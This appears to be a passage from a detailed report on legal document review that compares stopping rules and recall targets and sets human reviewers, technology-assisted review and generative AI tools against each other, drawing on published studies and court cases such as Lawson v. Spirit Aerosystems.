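The rule can also run alongside ordinary commercial software. Some other statistical rules must control which documents people read. AutoStop, as described by Bron and colleagues, draws each batch by weighted random sampling and uses about 20 gigabytes of memory for 15,000 documents. A law firm usually cannot change how its software selects documents, and its lawyers may also add documents they found by keyword or already knew about.

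The bound holds only if the sample is coded correctly and the collection is complete before sampling starts. Lewis and colleagues leave to future work the common case where new documents arrive during the review, and the case where coders disagree about the sample. They also treat a document as found once a person has read it, even if that reviewer wrongly codes it non-responsive and the other side never receives it. The guarantee therefore covers the extent of the search but not the reviewers' accuracy. A party could extend the guarantee to the reviewers' coding by counting a hidden document only when they also code it responsive. The count might then never reach j, which would reveal a problem.

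### Is a recall target the right goal?

Two papers from 2026 argue that a search should end when it has answered the searcher's question. In their paper on confidence-based stopping, Fletcher and Stevenson consider a doctor who wants to know whether a diagnostic test detects more than 75% of cases. As people find relevant studies, a statistical model pools the results and calculates a 95% confidence interval for the share of cases the test detects. The search stops when the whole interval lies above or below 75%.

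Across the 135 medical tasks, this rule led to the same conclusion as the full evidence 93% of the time. It saved 74% of the reading but found only 42% of the relevant studies. The knee method with a fixed bound of 2 saved 75% of the reading and led to the same conclusion as the full evidence 98% of the time, but the new rule was better at continuing when the evidence was inconclusive. The new rule is also a heuristic, as Fletcher and Stevenson acknowledge. It too is open to sequential bias, because it checks a confidence interval after every study and stops the first time the interval clears the threshold.

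The other paper puts a price on the decision. Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening*, compare the cost of reading one more document with what it might contribute. The search continues only while

(chance that the next document matters) × (value of knowing the truth) > (cost of reading it)

The value of knowing the truth is the expected loss from acting on present beliefs. Suppose an adviser is about to recommend filing a patent application and thinks there is a 10% chance that an earlier invention defeats it. If that mistake would cost £50,000, knowing for certain whether such an invention exists is worth £5,000. If one does exist, suppose the next document has a 0.05% chance of revealing it. Reading that document is then worth at most 0.05% of £5,000, or £2.50. If reading it costs £5, the adviser should stop.

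Fletcher and Stevenson tested the idea on 1,000 patent searches, half of which had an earlier invention to find. When the rule required strong evidence before abandoning an application, the search stopped after 3.4 documents on average and led to the right decision 89% of the time. Reading a fixed 100 documents raised this to 96%. The quantile bound required reading 2,148 documents and always led to the right decision. However, the experiment set the cost of reading one document at a thousandth of the sum of the four payoffs for right and wrong decisions. Reading 2,148 documents therefore cost more than twice that sum, so the bound was almost certain to do worse on net payoff. Fletcher and Stevenson also tuned the bound's recall target and confidence level to maximize net payoff, rather than holding them at 80% and 95%.

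The results on 68 medical outcomes were closer. When strong evidence was again required, the best decision-theoretic version stopped after 465 documents, and its conclusions matched those from the full evidence in 94% of cases. The knee method stopped after 1,586 documents and matched in 96%. When weak evidence was enough, a fixed limit of 100 documents gave the highest net payoff.

Neither paper used legal documents, and their central assumption, that one person reads, decides and bears the consequences, as the patent adviser does, does not fit document production. In a lawsuit, the producing party pays for the reading, while the requesting party needs the documents. Finding a damaging email may be a loss for the producing party, so under a rule based on its own payoffs it would stop immediately. The method suits a lawyer who searches the client's own files to decide whether to settle, or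 who looks through a production for one decisive email. For production itself, a court would have to set the payoffs. Courts already weigh burden against likely benefit under the proportionality test, but no judge is likely to put a price on each undiscovered document.

Cormack and Grossman object to fixed targets on grounds that apply to litigation. Under a 70% recall target, all responsive documents count equally, and all results above 70% are considered equally good. The target also makes no allowance for reasonable disagreement over marginal documents, which can decide whether a review passes. Suppose one method always finds 71% of responsive documents, while another finds 95% in nine cases out of ten and 65% in the tenth. Most requesting parties would prefer the second method, even though only the first always meets the target. Cormack and Grossman suggest a quadratic loss function,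 which squares the shortfall from the ideal so that large failures count most. If the ideal is 100% recall, the average loss is about 0.084 for the first method and 0.015 for the second.

This is a good way to choose between methods, but it is less useful for deciding when to end a particular review. The producing party knows its documents and has an interest in calling the missing ones unimportant. A recall target can be checked without trusting that party's view of which documents matter. The Broiler Chicken protocol combines the two by measuring recall and then having both sides look at the responsive documents found in the validation sample. A guaranteed minimum recall fits well into such an arrangement, as long as nobody treats it as proof that the missing documents don't matter.

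### When a language model labels everything at once

In generative AI review, the party must decide where to draw the line between responsive and non-responsive documents, and when to stop rewriting the prompt. It does not have to decide when to stop reading, because nobody reads down a ranked list.

If the model scores each document, the quantile bound can set the cut-off score. *TiAb Review Plugin* (2026) describes a medical screening tool in which a language model gives each article a probability of inclusion and is prompted to include articles when in doubt. Lewis and colleagues note that their rule also works on a finished ranking from a classifier. With a random sample of 22 responsive documents, the party would sort them from highest to lowest score and set the cut-off at the 21st document's score. Counting every document with that score or higher as responsive then guarantees 80%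 recall at 95% confidence.

The rule uses only the order of the scores, so they don't have to be accurate probabilities. Quant, another method that Bron and colleagues describe, adds up the predicted probabilities to estimate how many relevant documents remain. That works only if the probabilities are accurate. For example, about 30% of the documents scored 0.3 must be relevant. The party would have to establish this accuracy separately.

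The finite-sample audits of Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also suit this kind of review. They require the party to fix its possible cut-offs before anyone sees the audit labels. In one example, a party considers selecting the top 15%, 30% or 38% of 100,000 items and wants the relevant items it misses to be no more than 1% of the collection. It codes 300 random items from below each cut-off and finds none relevant. The upper limits on missed relevant items, which hold together at 95% confidence, are then 1.16%, 0.95% and 0.84% of the collection. The party selects the top 30%, the smallest selection that meets its target.

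If the party also fixes the 1% target in advance, it can use a better procedure. It tests the most inclusive cut-off first, then moves to narrower ones, stops at the first failure and uses the last cut-off that passed. Each test can then use the full 5% allowance for error. With the same samples, the limit for the top 15% falls to about 0.84%, so the party can select half as many documents. The overall chance of error is still at most 5%, because the party goes wrong only if the first inadequate cut-off it tests passes. This bound does not hold if the party starts with the narrowest cut-off and stops at the first success.

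The 1% in this example is a share of the collection, so it does not guarantee high recall, just as a low elusion figure does not. If only 2,000 of the items are relevant, missing 1,000 of them would give 50% recall. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari support their method with proofs and worked calculations but have not run it on a real collection.

A model that answers only yes or no gives the party a single cutoff, which it can audit but not adjust. If the audit fails, the party has to revise the prompt, and sequential bias returns. A party that tests successive prompts on the same control set and stops at the first good result will overestimate its recall, so each revised prompt needs a fresh sample. Alternatively, the party could write ten prompts in advance and audit them all. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari calculate that, to show with 95% confidence that elusion is below 1%, it would need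 to sample 528 documents from each null set and find none responsive, compared with 299 for a single prompt.

People read far less in a generative AI review than in CAL, but the sample needed to guarantee recall is the same size. If 1% of a million documents are responsive, people in a CAL review read at least 8,000 responsive documents to reach 80% recall, and a random sample of 2,200 adds about a quarter to that. In a generative AI review, the sample may be most of what people read, so a party that wants to save money will be tempted to cut it first.

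## How much do machines and human reviewers find?

The quantile bound guarantees that people will read most of the responsive documents, but reviewers can still misjudge what they read. Researchers have been measuring how much searches find since at least 1985, when David Blair and M. E. Maron tested keyword searching. The searchers stopped when they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, but they had found 20%, as Cormack and Grossman recount in *Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall* (2017).

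### What keyword searches miss

Some keyword searches do much better than that, but it is hard to tell in advance which will. In 2014, Cormack and Grossman measured eight queries in *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Protocols for Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery*. Four came from real legal matters, where the requesting party had either written the search terms or negotiated them before the review. The last column of the table is calculated from their other figures.

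| Matter | Search terms | Recall | Precision | Share of the collection retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 54.5% | 4.5% | about 4% |
| B | 98 | 99.1% | 1.9% | about 80% |
| C | 46 | 25.9% | 2.6% | about 4% |
| D | 9 | 94.5% | 32.5% | about 11% |

The 98-term query found nearly all the responsive documents because it matched most of the collection. The 46-term query found only about 300 of 1,170 responsive documents, while a nine-term query did well on both measures. The other four queries, written for mock lawsuits, had recall between 44% and 87%. In the real matters, a document counted as responsive if the party finally produced it. If the party overlooked other responsive documents, the true recall of these queries was probably lower.

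Parties often negotiate over hit reports, which count how many times each search term appears in the collection. Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, object that these counts give little useful information about the terms' quality. A term with few hits may be precise, or it may be the wrong word.

The software and the human reviewers each miss more responsive documents. In the earlier example of a keyword search followed by TAR, overall recall was 56%. If reviewers then correctly code only 75% of the responsive documents they see, it falls to 42%. These figures are Grossman and Cormack's illustration, but their 2018 chapter also gives a real example, *Global Aerospace v. Landow Aviation*. The producing party promised at least 75% recall and reported 81%, but that figure covered only the software's selection. An independent assessment put the reviewers' recall on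 the selected documents at about 70%, which would make overall recall 57%.

### Software against people

In 2010 Herbert Roitblat, Anne Kershaw and Patrick Oot revisited a review that 225 attorneys had done for the Justice Department's examination of Verizon's purchase of MCI. They had two new teams of human reviewers and two commercial TAR systems code documents from the same matter, then scored all four against the attorneys' original production.

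| | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Human review A | 49% | 20% |
| Human review B | 54% | 18% |
| TAR system C | 46% | 27% |
| TAR system D | 53% | 29% |

Grossman and Cormack warn against concluding that each of the four reviews missed half of the responsive documents, because the original attorneys also made mistakes and debatable decisions. Comparing the four reviews with each other is more reliable. The software found about as many responsive documents as people did and wrongly flagged fewer non-responsive ones.

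Grossman and Cormack's 2011 study used data from the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), an annual evaluation of search methods that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology co-sponsors. In 2009, eleven teams searched emails from the energy company Enron for documents responsive to mock requests. Volunteer reviewers coded a random sample, the teams could appeal any decision, and a senior lawyer ruled on the appeals. Grossman and Cormack compared the volunteers with the teams whose software most consistently got the best results. The volunteers averaged 59% recall and 32% precision, while the software-assisted reviews averaged 77% and 85%. Only the difference in precision was statistically significant. In the software-assisted reviews, people read about 2% of the collection.

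Courts in the United States, Ireland, England and Australia cited this study when they first approved TAR, but it does not show that any product sold as TAR will do as well. The eleven teams completed 24 reviews, 15 of which had F1 scores between 2% and 43%. F1 is an average of recall and precision that is high only when both are high. Cormack himself had led one of the winning teams. Critics argued that the volunteers were poorly trained, that the appeals favored the teams, and that the senior lawyer could see the decisions under appeal.

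### Which training method needs the least reading

In the 2014 experiment that measured the keyword queries, Cormack and Grossman also compared three ways of training a classifier. They simulated a reviewer by replaying coding decisions from earlier reviews, then counted how many documents, including training documents, that reviewer would have read to reach 75% recall. The eight collections each held between about 290,000 and 1.1 million documents.

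| Documents the reviewer codes for training | Documents read to reach 75% recall |
|---|---|
| Top-ranked (CAL) | 4,000 to 18,000 |
| Least certain | 5,000 to 18,000 |
| Random | 7,000 to 99,000 |

The last two rows assume that the party stops training at the best possible moment, which it could identify only in hindsight. In one matter, a party that trained on the documents whose classification was least certain would have needed to read 12,000 documents in total if it had stopped training after 8,000, but 210,000 if it had stopped after 2,000. CAL avoids this decision because training continues throughout the review.

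Random training performed badly because responsive documents made up less than 4% of every collection. In one matter, a random sample of 1,000 documents contained only two responsive ones. CAL needed 637,000 readings when it started from that sample, compared with 6,000 when it started from the results of a simple keyword search. Keywords can therefore be useful for finding the first training examples, even though they are risky as a filter.

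Because Cormack and Grossman developed CAL, comparisons with other teams' methods are important. In the TREC Total Recall tracks of 2015 and 2016, which the two helped to run, teams competed against a fully automatic version of CAL. They could use any method, including hand-written queries, and the collections included governors' emails, hacker forums and intensive-care records. Grossman and Cormack report that no team achieved consistently higher recall for the same amount of reading. They also tested whether CAL overlooks unusual kinds of document. By the time it had found nearly all the responsive documents, it had also found nearly all of those in each file type and subtopic.

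These results measure how well software ranks documents for a perfectly consistent reviewer. The TREC server returned a previously assigned label for each document a team submitted, so a relevant document counted as found as soon as it was submitted, even though a real reviewer might have rejected it.

### Why recall depends on who codes the sample

Researchers measure agreement between two coders by their overlap, or Jaccard index:

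overlap = (documents both mark responsive) ÷ (documents at least one marks responsive)

If two lawyers each mark 100 documents responsive and 67 of these are the same, they have marked 133 different documents between them, and the overlap is 67/133, or about 0.50. Real coders often agree less than that. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, collected these published figures:

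| Coders | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Original attorneys and each new review team, Verizon–MCI | 0.158 and 0.163 |
| A retired analyst and each of two others | 0.295 and 0.350 |
| One state archivist, coding the same emails twice | 0.602, 0.642 and 0.806 |

The archivist, Roger Christman, had classified 401,960 emails from the administration of Virginia's governor Tim Kaine. At least two years later, he coded 2,798 of them again without seeing his earlier decisions. He made three kinds of decision, including whether an email concerned the Virginia Tech shooting and so fell under a legal hold. On that question, the overlap between his first and second reviews was 0.806. Two months after the second review, he did a third review of the 901 documents on which he had contradicted himself and remarked that "this was a challenging review".

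Disagreement about what is relevant limits the measured recall of any review. Suppose one expert reads every document in a collection and a second codes a sample to check the work. Ellen Voorhees estimated in 2000 that the first expert would score about 65% recall and 65% precision because of disagreement alone. Even a search that missed nothing would get the same score if the first expert decided what to produce. Grossman and Cormack estimate that a majority vote of three experts might reach about 75% on both measures.

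A recall of 70% measured by an independent coder may therefore indicate a better review than 80% measured by the team that did the review, since the team is likely to repeat its own interpretation of the request. Grossman and Cormack add that this does not permit a producing party to deliberately leave out 35% of the responsive documents.

Even small coding error rates can distort recall when responsive documents are rare, as the earlier null-set example showed. In the 2009 TREC evaluation, the best teams' estimated recall on four topics rose from below 20% in the draft results to about 80% in the final ones, after the senior lawyer ruled on the appeals. William Webber and colleagues blamed bias among the coders, but Cormack and Grossman show that ordinary error rates explain the change equally well, because the sample represented more than 700,000 non-responsive documents.

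In the same 2017 paper, Cormack and Grossman measured how much a reviewer's own decisions reduce recall. They took 49 search topics that several government assessors had already coded, treated one assessor as the reviewer and scored the result against another. The software showed the reviewer 94% of the relevant documents, but recall fell to 55% after the reviewer rejected those that seemed irrelevant. An assessor who read the entire collection would have achieved 57% recall, with lower precision and about 25 times as much reading. When an additional assessor settled the disagreements between the software and the reviewer, recall rose to 64%.

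On the archivist's emails, this kind of second look gave on average about the same recall as his full review (93% against 95%) and better precision (88% against 83%). Part of the gain in precision probably came from the second look itself, which his original review did not have. With this method, he would have needed to read only 10% of the emails for the legal hold, but 87% to identify archival records, because so many of the emails were archival.

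Coders who label a sample to measure recall should not know how anyone labeled the documents before. Grossman and Cormack compare coders who do know to Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic. Hans could answer only when the questioner knew the answer, because he was reacting to the questioner's unconscious movements. A coder who can see the earlier label may likewise follow it, and the sample will then understate the review's error rate. Confidence intervals don't account for this bias, because they cover only random sampling error.

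Blind coding does not always lead to the best decisions, however. One of the successful TREC teams in 2009 improved its results by re-reading documents on which its software and its reviewer disagreed. Cormack and Grossman leave open whether people make better second decisions when they know the first. A party can correct its review by re-reading such documents, and still measure the corrected review by having reviewers code a fresh sample blind.

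### The Redgrave study

In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave published *Generative AI for Complex Document Review*, a working paper by Robert Keeling and three colleagues. They ran two reviews of the same 45,004 documents from a public archive of the opioid manufacturer Mallinckrodt's files. In one, a lawyer wrote prompts for aiR for Review, Relativity's generative AI tool. In the other, 24 reviewers coded documents in an order set by Relativity's active learning software. Cimplifi, the company that ran the human review, says in its statement *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026) that the reviewers did not know they were part of a study.

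The request was deliberately difficult. A document was responsive only if it contained evidence of compliance with, violation of or reckless disregard for federal rules on drug marketing and controlled substances. A mention of opioids or sales was not enough. A subject-matter expert then coded a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing the results of either review, and marked 73 responsive. The document counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

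| | Generative AI | Active learning with reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Responsive documents found, of 73 | 64 | 47 |
| Documents flagged, of 1,000 | 224 | 120 |
| Recall | 87.7% (77.9% to 94.2%) | 64.4% (52.3% to 75.3%) |
| Precision | 28.6% (22.8% to 35.0%) | 39.2% (30.4% to 48.4%) |
| Elusion | 1% | 3% |
| Working time | 18 hours | 1,123 hours |

The difference in recall is too large to be explained by sampling error, but the AI also produced more false alarms. Across the whole collection, it would have flagged about 10,000 documents, about 7,200 of them non-responsive, while the human team would have flagged about 3,300 non-responsive documents. In *Results Are In*, an article on Relativity's website, Keeling accepts this trade-off and argues that flagging more documents is often worthwhile when a missed document could change the case.

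He also estimates that the AI saves about 98% of working time, but that assumes nobody reads the documents it flags. At 50 documents an hour, reading 10,000 flagged documents would take another 200 hours and reduce the saving to about 80%. If nobody reads them, the requesting party receives all 7,200 non-responsive documents.

After the blind coding, the expert looked again at 151 documents that he had marked non-responsive and the AI had flagged, this time with the AI's reasons and cited passages. He changed ten to responsive and six to borderline. Keeling presents this as evidence that the tool can help an expert catch mistakes. Cameron, in *Gen AI TAR*, a critique for the trade publication Legal IT Insider, replies that nobody can tell whether the AI corrected the expert or merely persuaded him. If the ten changes were right, the expert's blind coding had missed at least 10 of 83 responsive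 documents, or 12%. The expert did not reconsider any document that the AI had rejected, so the second look could only improve the AI's score.

Cameron also notes that the human team's own check, a standard sample of the documents it had set aside, indicated a recall of 100%, while the expert's sample indicated 64%. Cameron's explanation is that a reviewer who wrongly rejects a responsive document removes it from the production and also trains the software incorrectly, and that the usual check cannot detect either effect.

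### Was it the software or the reviewers?

Redgrave gave its data to Cormack and Grossman, who published a reanalysis in October 2026. They object that the study compared different tasks. The active learning review counted a document as found only if the software selected it and a reviewer then coded it responsive, which Cormack and Grossman call filtered review. The AI review counted every document the software flagged, which they call unfiltered review. Because the reviewers eventually coded all 45,004 documents, Cormack and Grossman were able to calculate recall for both tools on each basis.

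| Who makes the final decision | Recall, generative AI | Recall, active learning |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers (filtered) | 59.5% | 64% |
| Software (unfiltered) | 88% | 97.2% |

When reviewers made the final decisions, the two tools differed by only three or four documents in the expert's sample. Neither could have scored much higher, because the reviewers rejected about a third of the documents that the expert considered responsive.

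The unfiltered recall for active learning, 97.2%, helps to explain why the quality check was misleading. The software had shown reviewers about 71 of the 73 responsive documents, and they rejected about 24 of those. Only two responsive documents were among the 10,595 that nobody had read at that stage, so a check confined to the unread documents could easily find nothing wrong. The high recall also suggests that the reviewers' mistakes did little damage to the software's training, contrary to part of Cameron's explanation. The Broiler Chicken protocol would probably have exposed the problem, since it separately samples documents that reviewers coded non-responsive.

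The 97.2% recall does not show that active learning was the better tool, because reaching it would require a party to treat as responsive all 34,409 documents that the reviewers read. That is 76% of the collection, and by the expert's coding only about 9% of those documents were responsive. The AI reached 88% recall by flagging 22% of the collection. Cormack and Grossman acknowledge that a court would probably consider a review that selects 76% disproportionate. Their fairer comparison counts the responsive documents each method finds for the same number selected, and those differences were within the sampling error.

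They also tested Scalable Continuous Active Learning (S-CAL), a method they published in 2016. It trains on a fixed number of documents, then ranks the rest and estimates its own recall at every cut-off. They gave it the reviewers' labels for 2,000 documents outside the expert's sample and repeated the test 20 times. On average it roughly matched the generative AI, whether or not they counted the AI's borderline documents as responsive. At the cut-off where S-CAL estimated its recall and precision to be equal, its overlap with the expert was 0.361, compared with 0.322 for the reviewers who had trained it. A classifier can be more accurate than its training labels because it learns the general pattern in them and smooths over some of the individual mistakes.

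The generative AI came closer to the expert than either did when only its more confident predictions were counted, with an overlap of 0.421. Reaching 88% recall required a looser setting that included borderline documents and some that had caused errors, and the overlap fell to 0.275. The sample had only 73 responsive documents, so these differences are weak evidence for either side.

Cost is also hard to compare. S-CAL took 8 seconds to train and run on ordinary hardware, after less than an hour of preparation. But coding 2,000 documents at 50 an hour takes 40 hours, more than the 18 hours the lawyer spent on the AI review. The reviewers' time may be cheaper than the lawyer's, and the AI tool adds its own charge. When Cormack and Grossman asked Relativity what a subscription included and what extra use would cost, it declined to give figures. S-CAL has one clear advantage for a party that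 must reach a set recall, because it can continue down its ranking to 90% or beyond. The AI tool offered only two usable cut-offs and never got above 88%.

Both sides have an interest in the result. Cormack and Grossman invented the methods they defend, and Keeling wrote about his study on the website of the company whose product did well in it. His comparison still shows a practical difference, since a requesting party would have received 64% of the documents the expert wanted from the ordinary managed review and 88% from the AI. The reanalysis shows that much of this gain came from removing the reviewers' final decision, and that an older classifier could have achieved a similar result. Cameron therefore calls the AI "better at TAR" but not "better than TAR". He also notes that the working paper attributes the 64% to this particular team and set-up, not to active learning in general.

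### Generative AI in a closed investigation

The other 2026 study by Keeling and colleagues, in a law journal, used documents from a closed matter in which a real client had answered a regulator's subpoena. The team tested the same Relativity tool, which they understood to be running GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024. Their starting prompt was close to the original reviewers' written protocol. They tried it on 50 documents, discussed the disagreements, rewrote the prompt and tried it on another 50. One fault was that the tool treated certain industry terms as a sign of responsiveness wherever they appeared.

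They then ran the final prompt on 1,600 emails and attachments. Two attorneys who had led the original review divided the sample between them and coded every document again. They marked 559 as responsive.

| The tool's prediction | Documents | Responsive according to the attorneys |
|---|---|---|
| Responsive | 554 | 469 |
| Borderline | 368 | 69 |
| Not responsive | 600 | 10 |
| Junk | 62 | 2 |
| Error | 16 | 9 |

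Including the borderline documents raised recall from 83.9% to 96.2% but lowered precision from 84.7% to 58.4%. A party that included them would have to read or produce 368 more documents, 69 of them responsive.

The precision looks far better than the 28.6% in the Redgrave study, but much of the difference comes from richness. In this sample 35% of documents were responsive, against 7.3% in the opioid sample. If the AI in the Redgrave study had made errors at the same rates in a collection with 35% richness, its precision would have been about 73%. Keeling's working paper also predicts better precision in richer collections. Cormack and Grossman answer that the same reasoning would predict worse results on the full Mallinckrodt archive of 1.4 million documents if its richness is lower. They add that low richness does not always mean low precision. On the 2009 TREC topics, where at most 1.5%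 of documents were responsive, the best methods had a precision of 67% to 88%.

The benchmark in the closed investigation was also less independent than the one in the Redgrave study. The two attorneys who coded the sample had earlier resolved the disagreements that the team used to rewrite the prompt, so the prompt already reflected some of their interpretation of the subpoena. Keeling and colleagues conclude that the tool found responsive documents about as well as the attorney reviewers, with fewer false alarms, but their tables give no recall or precision for those reviewers on the 1,600 documents.

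The study is more informative about where the tool fails. Before the test, the team removed about 6% of the documents because they had no text, or too little or too much for the tool to process, so the recall figure does not cover them. The tool read each document separately, without its date field, its attachments or the documents it linked to. When the team asked it to find documents on an issue limited to 2023, it found all 17 but also flagged 76 others, mostly because it could not tell which year a document came from. The tool also did so badly on a set of industry workpapers that the team stopped after 50 documents. The workpapers were full of templates and checkboxes that disappear when software extracts the text.

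The human reviewers also made many coding errors. The tool and the original reviewers disagreed about at least one issue label on 380 of the same 1,600 emails and attachments. The attorneys sided entirely with the tool on 44% of these, entirely with the reviewers on 33%, and partly with each on the rest.

An earlier test had similar results. In *Beyond the Bar* (2024), Eugene Yang and colleagues prompted GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo with the review protocol from a live legal matter. According to Keeling and colleagues, the test reached 96% recall and 60% precision without any tuning for the case.

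### How far one case can go

Each of these generative AI studies covers a single matter. The confidence intervals in the Redgrave study show how much the result might change with another random sample from the same 45,004 documents, but not with a different request, team of reviewers or prompt writer. These factors can matter more than the choice of tool. In the 2009 TREC evaluation, all the teams searched the same Enron emails, yet their F1 scores ranged from 2% to 84%.

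In a single case, the AI could also score higher than the contract reviewers without being better at applying instructions, if the lawyer who wrote the prompt happened to read the request as the expert did and the reviewers read it more narrowly. Redgrave has kept its prompts confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether this happened. Cormack and Grossman also caution that results from the heavily publicized opioid litigation may not carry over to an obscure dispute. A language model may already have encountered a great deal about the companies and events in the opioid cases.

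To separate these effects, researchers would need several prompt writers and several human teams to work on the same requests in more than one case, and more than one expert to code the sample. Cameron also proposes testing the experts. Researchers would show an expert the AI's reasons for rejecting documents as well as for accepting them, and a second, independent expert would judge which of the first expert's resulting changes were correct.

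## How much recall is enough?

No federal rule sets a recall figure. In *Da Silva Moore*, the plaintiffs argued that Rule 26(g) required the defendant's lawyers to certify their production as "complete" and "correct". Magistrate Judge Andrew Peck replied that this stricter certification does not cover document productions, and that no lawyer could honestly certify a complete search of more than three million emails. *The Implications of Rule 26(g) on the Use of Technology-Assisted Review* (Schieneman and Gricks, 2013) concludes from this and similar rulings that a search must be reasonable and proportionate, and that no single level of recall satisfies the rule in every case. In 2024, a federal court in California required Uber to disclose its recall in lawsuits over sexual assaults on passengers. Ahmadia and colleagues report that the court declined to set a percentage.

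### Where the usual targets come from

Parties commonly propose targets between 70% and 85%. The 75% figure goes back to *Global Aerospace*, a 2012 Virginia case involving about 1.3 million documents. Schieneman and Gricks explain that the court compared this target with the alternatives. Keyword search had achieved 20% recall in Blair and Maron's experiment, and the volunteers in the 2009 TREC evaluation had averaged about 60%. The 75% target exceeded both, and the court accepted it while preserving the requesting party's right to object to the result.

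This comparison favored the software because the 60% measured an entire manual review, while the 75% covered only the software's selection. With the reviewers' errors included, overall recall was probably about 57%, slightly below the manual figure that had justified the target. Grossman and Cormack consider 70% to 80% achievable for a whole review with certain TAR methods, but the software alone would then have to find perhaps 85% to 95% of the responsive documents.

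### What the next document costs

The effort needed to reach a recall target depends on the gain curve, which the knee method also uses and which plots responsive documents found against documents read. The curve's slope is the share of responsive documents among those reviewers are currently reading. If one document in ten is responsive, reviewers read ten documents, on average, to find each additional responsive one.

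The table gives an invented example with 10,000 responsive documents. It assumes 50 readings an hour at $110 an hour, the average rate for attorney review in a Kansas case that Ahmadia and colleagues cite.

| Change in recall | Responsive documents found | Documents read | Readings per find | Cost per find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 75% | 7,500 | 15,000 | 2 | $4.40 |
| 75% to 85% | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 | $22 |
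| 85% to 95% | 1,000 | 40,000 | 40 | $88 |

The Federal Trade Commission asked Uber to raise recall from 75% to 85%. The same increase here would take two-thirds as much reading as reaching 75% did, and five times as much reading for each responsive document found. With a better ranking, it might require reading 2,000 documents. If the remaining responsive documents were scattered through the collection, it might require reading 200,000.

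Cormack and Grossman therefore recommend using the slope to judge proportionality. In CAL, reviewers can estimate it from the latest batches. S-CAL estimates the whole curve, so a party can identify the point of diminishing returns. However, the slope in the latest batches measures only the cost of continuing and does not reveal responsive documents that the software has ranked near the bottom.

In *Lawson v. Spirit Aerosystems, Inc* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas weighed these costs. Lawson, a former chief executive, had sued Spirit, an aircraft-parts company that had stopped his retirement payments. Spirit wanted to end its TAR review at 65% recall. Lawson replied that 75% to 85% was more typical, and Spirit estimated that reaching 85% could cost up to $35,000 more. Spirit agreed to 80% and eventually reached 85%. By then, its first-level reviewers had marked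 about 800 further documents responsive, but Spirit declined to produce them because it had met the agreed target.

Spirit estimated that checking and producing these documents, with about 1,000 attached ones, would cost more than $30,000, or about $38 for each responsive document. That is close to the average of $33 per document for the whole search, which produced about 24,000 documents for $791,700, according to Ahmadia and colleagues. So cost alone hardly explains why the court refused to order production. The court was also satisfied that Lawson had already had a fair chance to get what he needed through TAR and separate targeted productions. Lawson had declined to pay for the extra work, and later in 2020 the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas ordered him to pay Spirit's TAR expenses.

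Lawson warned that the refusal would invite "discovery gamesmanship". His concern was reasonable, because a recall target is meant to determine when a party may stop searching, and Spirit used it to withhold documents that its reviewers had already found.

In the 2013 *Biomet* hip-implant litigation, Biomet had used keywords and removed duplicates to cut 19.5 million documents to 2.5 million before applying TAR. The plaintiffs wanted TAR applied to the original collection. The judge refused because this would cost millions of dollars and Biomet's tests suggested that it would find only "a comparatively modest number of documents". Schieneman and Gricks calculate from the same tests that the keywords had missed about 147,000 of 374,000 relevant documents, so recall was at most 61%. The number looked modest because it was only 0.94% of the documents left out. If the extra search had cost $2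 million and recovered half of the missed documents, each would have cost about $27, less than the average in *Lawson*.

### Do the missed documents contain anything new?

Whether another 1,000 documents are worth $22,000 depends on what is in them. *FOMO* (Roitblat, 2020) argues that they will usually repeat what the other side already has. The same fact often appears in several documents, so a review can miss many documents without missing any facts.

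His model follows one topic, which may be a broad subject or a specific fact. Suppose a review found 100,000 responsive documents and none of them contains the topic. With 95% confidence, the highest share p of responsive documents that could contain it satisfies

(1 − p)^100,000 = 0.05

which gives about one document in 33,000. If recall was 80%, the review missed 25,000 responsive documents. The chance that at least one of them contains a topic this common is

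1 − (1 − p)^25,000 ≈ 53%

Roitblat multiplies this by the 5% chance that such a topic would be absent from the documents found, and gets 2.6%. In *Probably Reasonable Search in eDiscovery*, Roitblat (2022) extends the calculation to lower recall and concludes that even at 50% recall, there is less than a 5% chance of finding another significant piece of information.

The result cannot exceed 5% because the calculation multiplies a probability by 5%. It would still be 5% at 1% recall. The same equations also give a higher chance of missing rarer topics. If 100,000 documents are found and 100,000 are missed, a topic that occurs in one responsive document in 144,000 has a 50% chance of being absent from the found documents and a 50% chance of appearing in the missed ones, so the chance of both is 25%.

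A more direct calculation starts with the number of responsive documents that contain a fact. If a review misses documents at random, the chance that it misses all m of them is about

(1 − recall)^m

| Recall | Roitblat's estimate | Fact in one document | Fact in two | Fact in five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.6% | 20% | 4% | 0.03% |
| 70% | 3.6% | 30% | 9% | 0.2% |
| 60% | 4.3% | 40% | 16% | 1% |
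| 50% | 4.75% | 50% | 25% | 3% |

Roitblat's conclusion holds for facts that many documents repeat, but not for facts that only one or two documents contain, and a case may depend on several of these. If ten facts each appear in a single document, a review with 80% recall has an 89% chance of missing at least one. Roitblat expects topics to be distributed like words, with a few very common and most rare. He notes that 69% of the different words in Shakespeare's plays appear ten times or fewer.

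His two data sets contain no topics that rare. One consists of 1,676 short statements expressing prejudice, which software sorted into 100 topics by looking for words that tend to occur together. A classifier found 81% of the statements and missed 318, but the ones it found covered all 100 topics. The rarest topic had about four statements, so the chance of missing all four at random was about 0.1%.

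The other data set has almost 12 million web pages in 64 categories. Roitblat shuffled the pages 2,000 times and counted how many he had to go through to see every category. In 95% of the shuffles, the first 18.4% of the pages included them all. The formula above gives a similar result: a sample of that size has about a 5% chance of missing at least one of the two rarest categories, which had about 17 and 19 pages. The experiment confirms the arithmetic for broad categories, but a category of web page is very different from an email that shows who approved a payment.

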